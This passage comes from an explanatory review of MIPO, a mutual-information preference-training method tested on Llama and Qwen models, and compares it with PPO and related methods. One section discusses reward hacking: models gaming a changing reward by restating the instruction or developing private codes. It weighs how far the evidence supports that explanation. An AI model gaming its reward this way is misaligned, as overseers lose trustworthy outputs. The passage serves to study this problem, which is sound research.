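MIPO raised the average score for every model, but by less than a point at 7 billion parameters. Training models to imitate the same preferred responses often lowered scores, so the benefit came from contrasting those responses with the rejected ones. Training Llama 1B on its own GSM8K arithmetic answers raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 22.0% to 29.5%, even though most of those answers were wrong. To explain this, Nam and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model can learn from a wrong answer when it is paired with a worse one.

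The formula for the ideal model suggests that the training may also help by raising p(y|x) to a power above 1, which makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. This helps when the most likely answer is right, but it also strengthens that answer when it is wrong. Nam and colleagues found that the trained models were more confident in their correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

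In the comparison with PPO, a language model saw the correct answer and scored each of PPO's responses from 1 to 5, whereas researchers usually reward arithmetic with a program that checks the final number. With Llama 1B, training on these scores lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 22.0% to 10.7%, which suggests a poor reward or unstable training. MIPO may still match training that makes weak use of correct answers, but these results don't show that it can replace a reliable checker.

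The gains also depended on how the wrong responses were paired with prompts. On SVAMP, the other arithmetic set, Llama 1B's score rose from 51.7% to 60.1% when the rejected responses came from reshuffling, but only to 52.2% with random prompts.

### Does a changing reward cause reward hacking?

MIPO's reward stays fixed because the original model writes all the pairs. The PPO runs with the information reward computed it from the probabilities of the model being trained, and Nam and colleagues suspected that this makes reward hacking more likely. A fixed reward protects better against the model developing private codes, but it still favours responses that restate the instruction.

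Their clearest evidence is Qwen 1.5B on Community Alignment, where PPO with the information reward won 39.7% of comparisons and prompting alone won 63.5%. Other results fit the explanation less well:

- With Llama 1B, the same changing reward did slightly better than prompting on average.
- PPO with a frozen judge failed just as badly on Qwen 1.5B. Its win rate on PRISM fell from 39.2% to 13.9%, although that reward did not change during training.
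- The SAMI-style loss also uses the changing model's probabilities, and on average it beat prompting with all five models.
- With Qwen 7B, adding the changing information reward to the judge's score raised the average from 73.4% to 76.3%, above MIPO's 71.4%.

The last result comes from one run of each method, but it suggests that a changing reward can be useful when combined with a competent judge. Small models make poor judges, which may be why the same combination failed with Qwen 1.5B.

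MIPO and PPO differ in more than whether the reward is fixed. PPO samples new responses throughout training, and its listed KL penalty weight was 0.001, while MIPO's β was 0.1. The two weights aren't directly comparable if the rewards have different scales, but a weak penalty could explain some of the damage. Running PPO with the information reward from a frozen copy would isolate the effect of a changing reward, but Nam and colleagues do not report such a run. They also print no responses from the PPO-trained models, so it is unclear whether those models restated the context, wrote gibberish or simply became worse at the task.

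### Information alongside human labels or correct answers

Some related methods give mutual information a smaller role. In RMiPO, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, let human or model judges decide which response is better, and use information only to decide how hard each pair should push. The preferred response has to lead by a margin γ, which is

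γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) × exp(−max(0, Δ)),

where Δ is the pointwise mutual information of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If the preferred response is no more specific to the prompt than the other, the margin is at its maximum. A lead of 3 nats removes 95% of the adjustable part.

Liao and colleagues chose this measure because a plain difference in log-probability also favours stock replies such as "That's a great question", the problem Li and colleagues had found in chatbots. The model being trained calculates the information, so the measure changes during training. But a high score can't turn a rejected response into a preferred one, which limits what the model could gain by inflating the score. Liao and colleagues report that RMiPO cuts training costs by 15% to 20% and improves results.

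*Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) keeps the answer the same and changes the prompt. Its method, CoIPO, trains a model to associate a known correct answer more strongly with the right prompt than with a prompt for a different task, even when the prompt contains errors. The model cannot improve its score by restating the prompt, because it does not choose the answer. However, the method requires someone to supply the correct answers.

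MIPO is the only one of these methods that rewards information about the prompt without ratings or correct answers. The published evidence for it comes from experiments on open-weight Llama and Qwen models, and Nam and colleagues do not describe its use in a deployed assistant.
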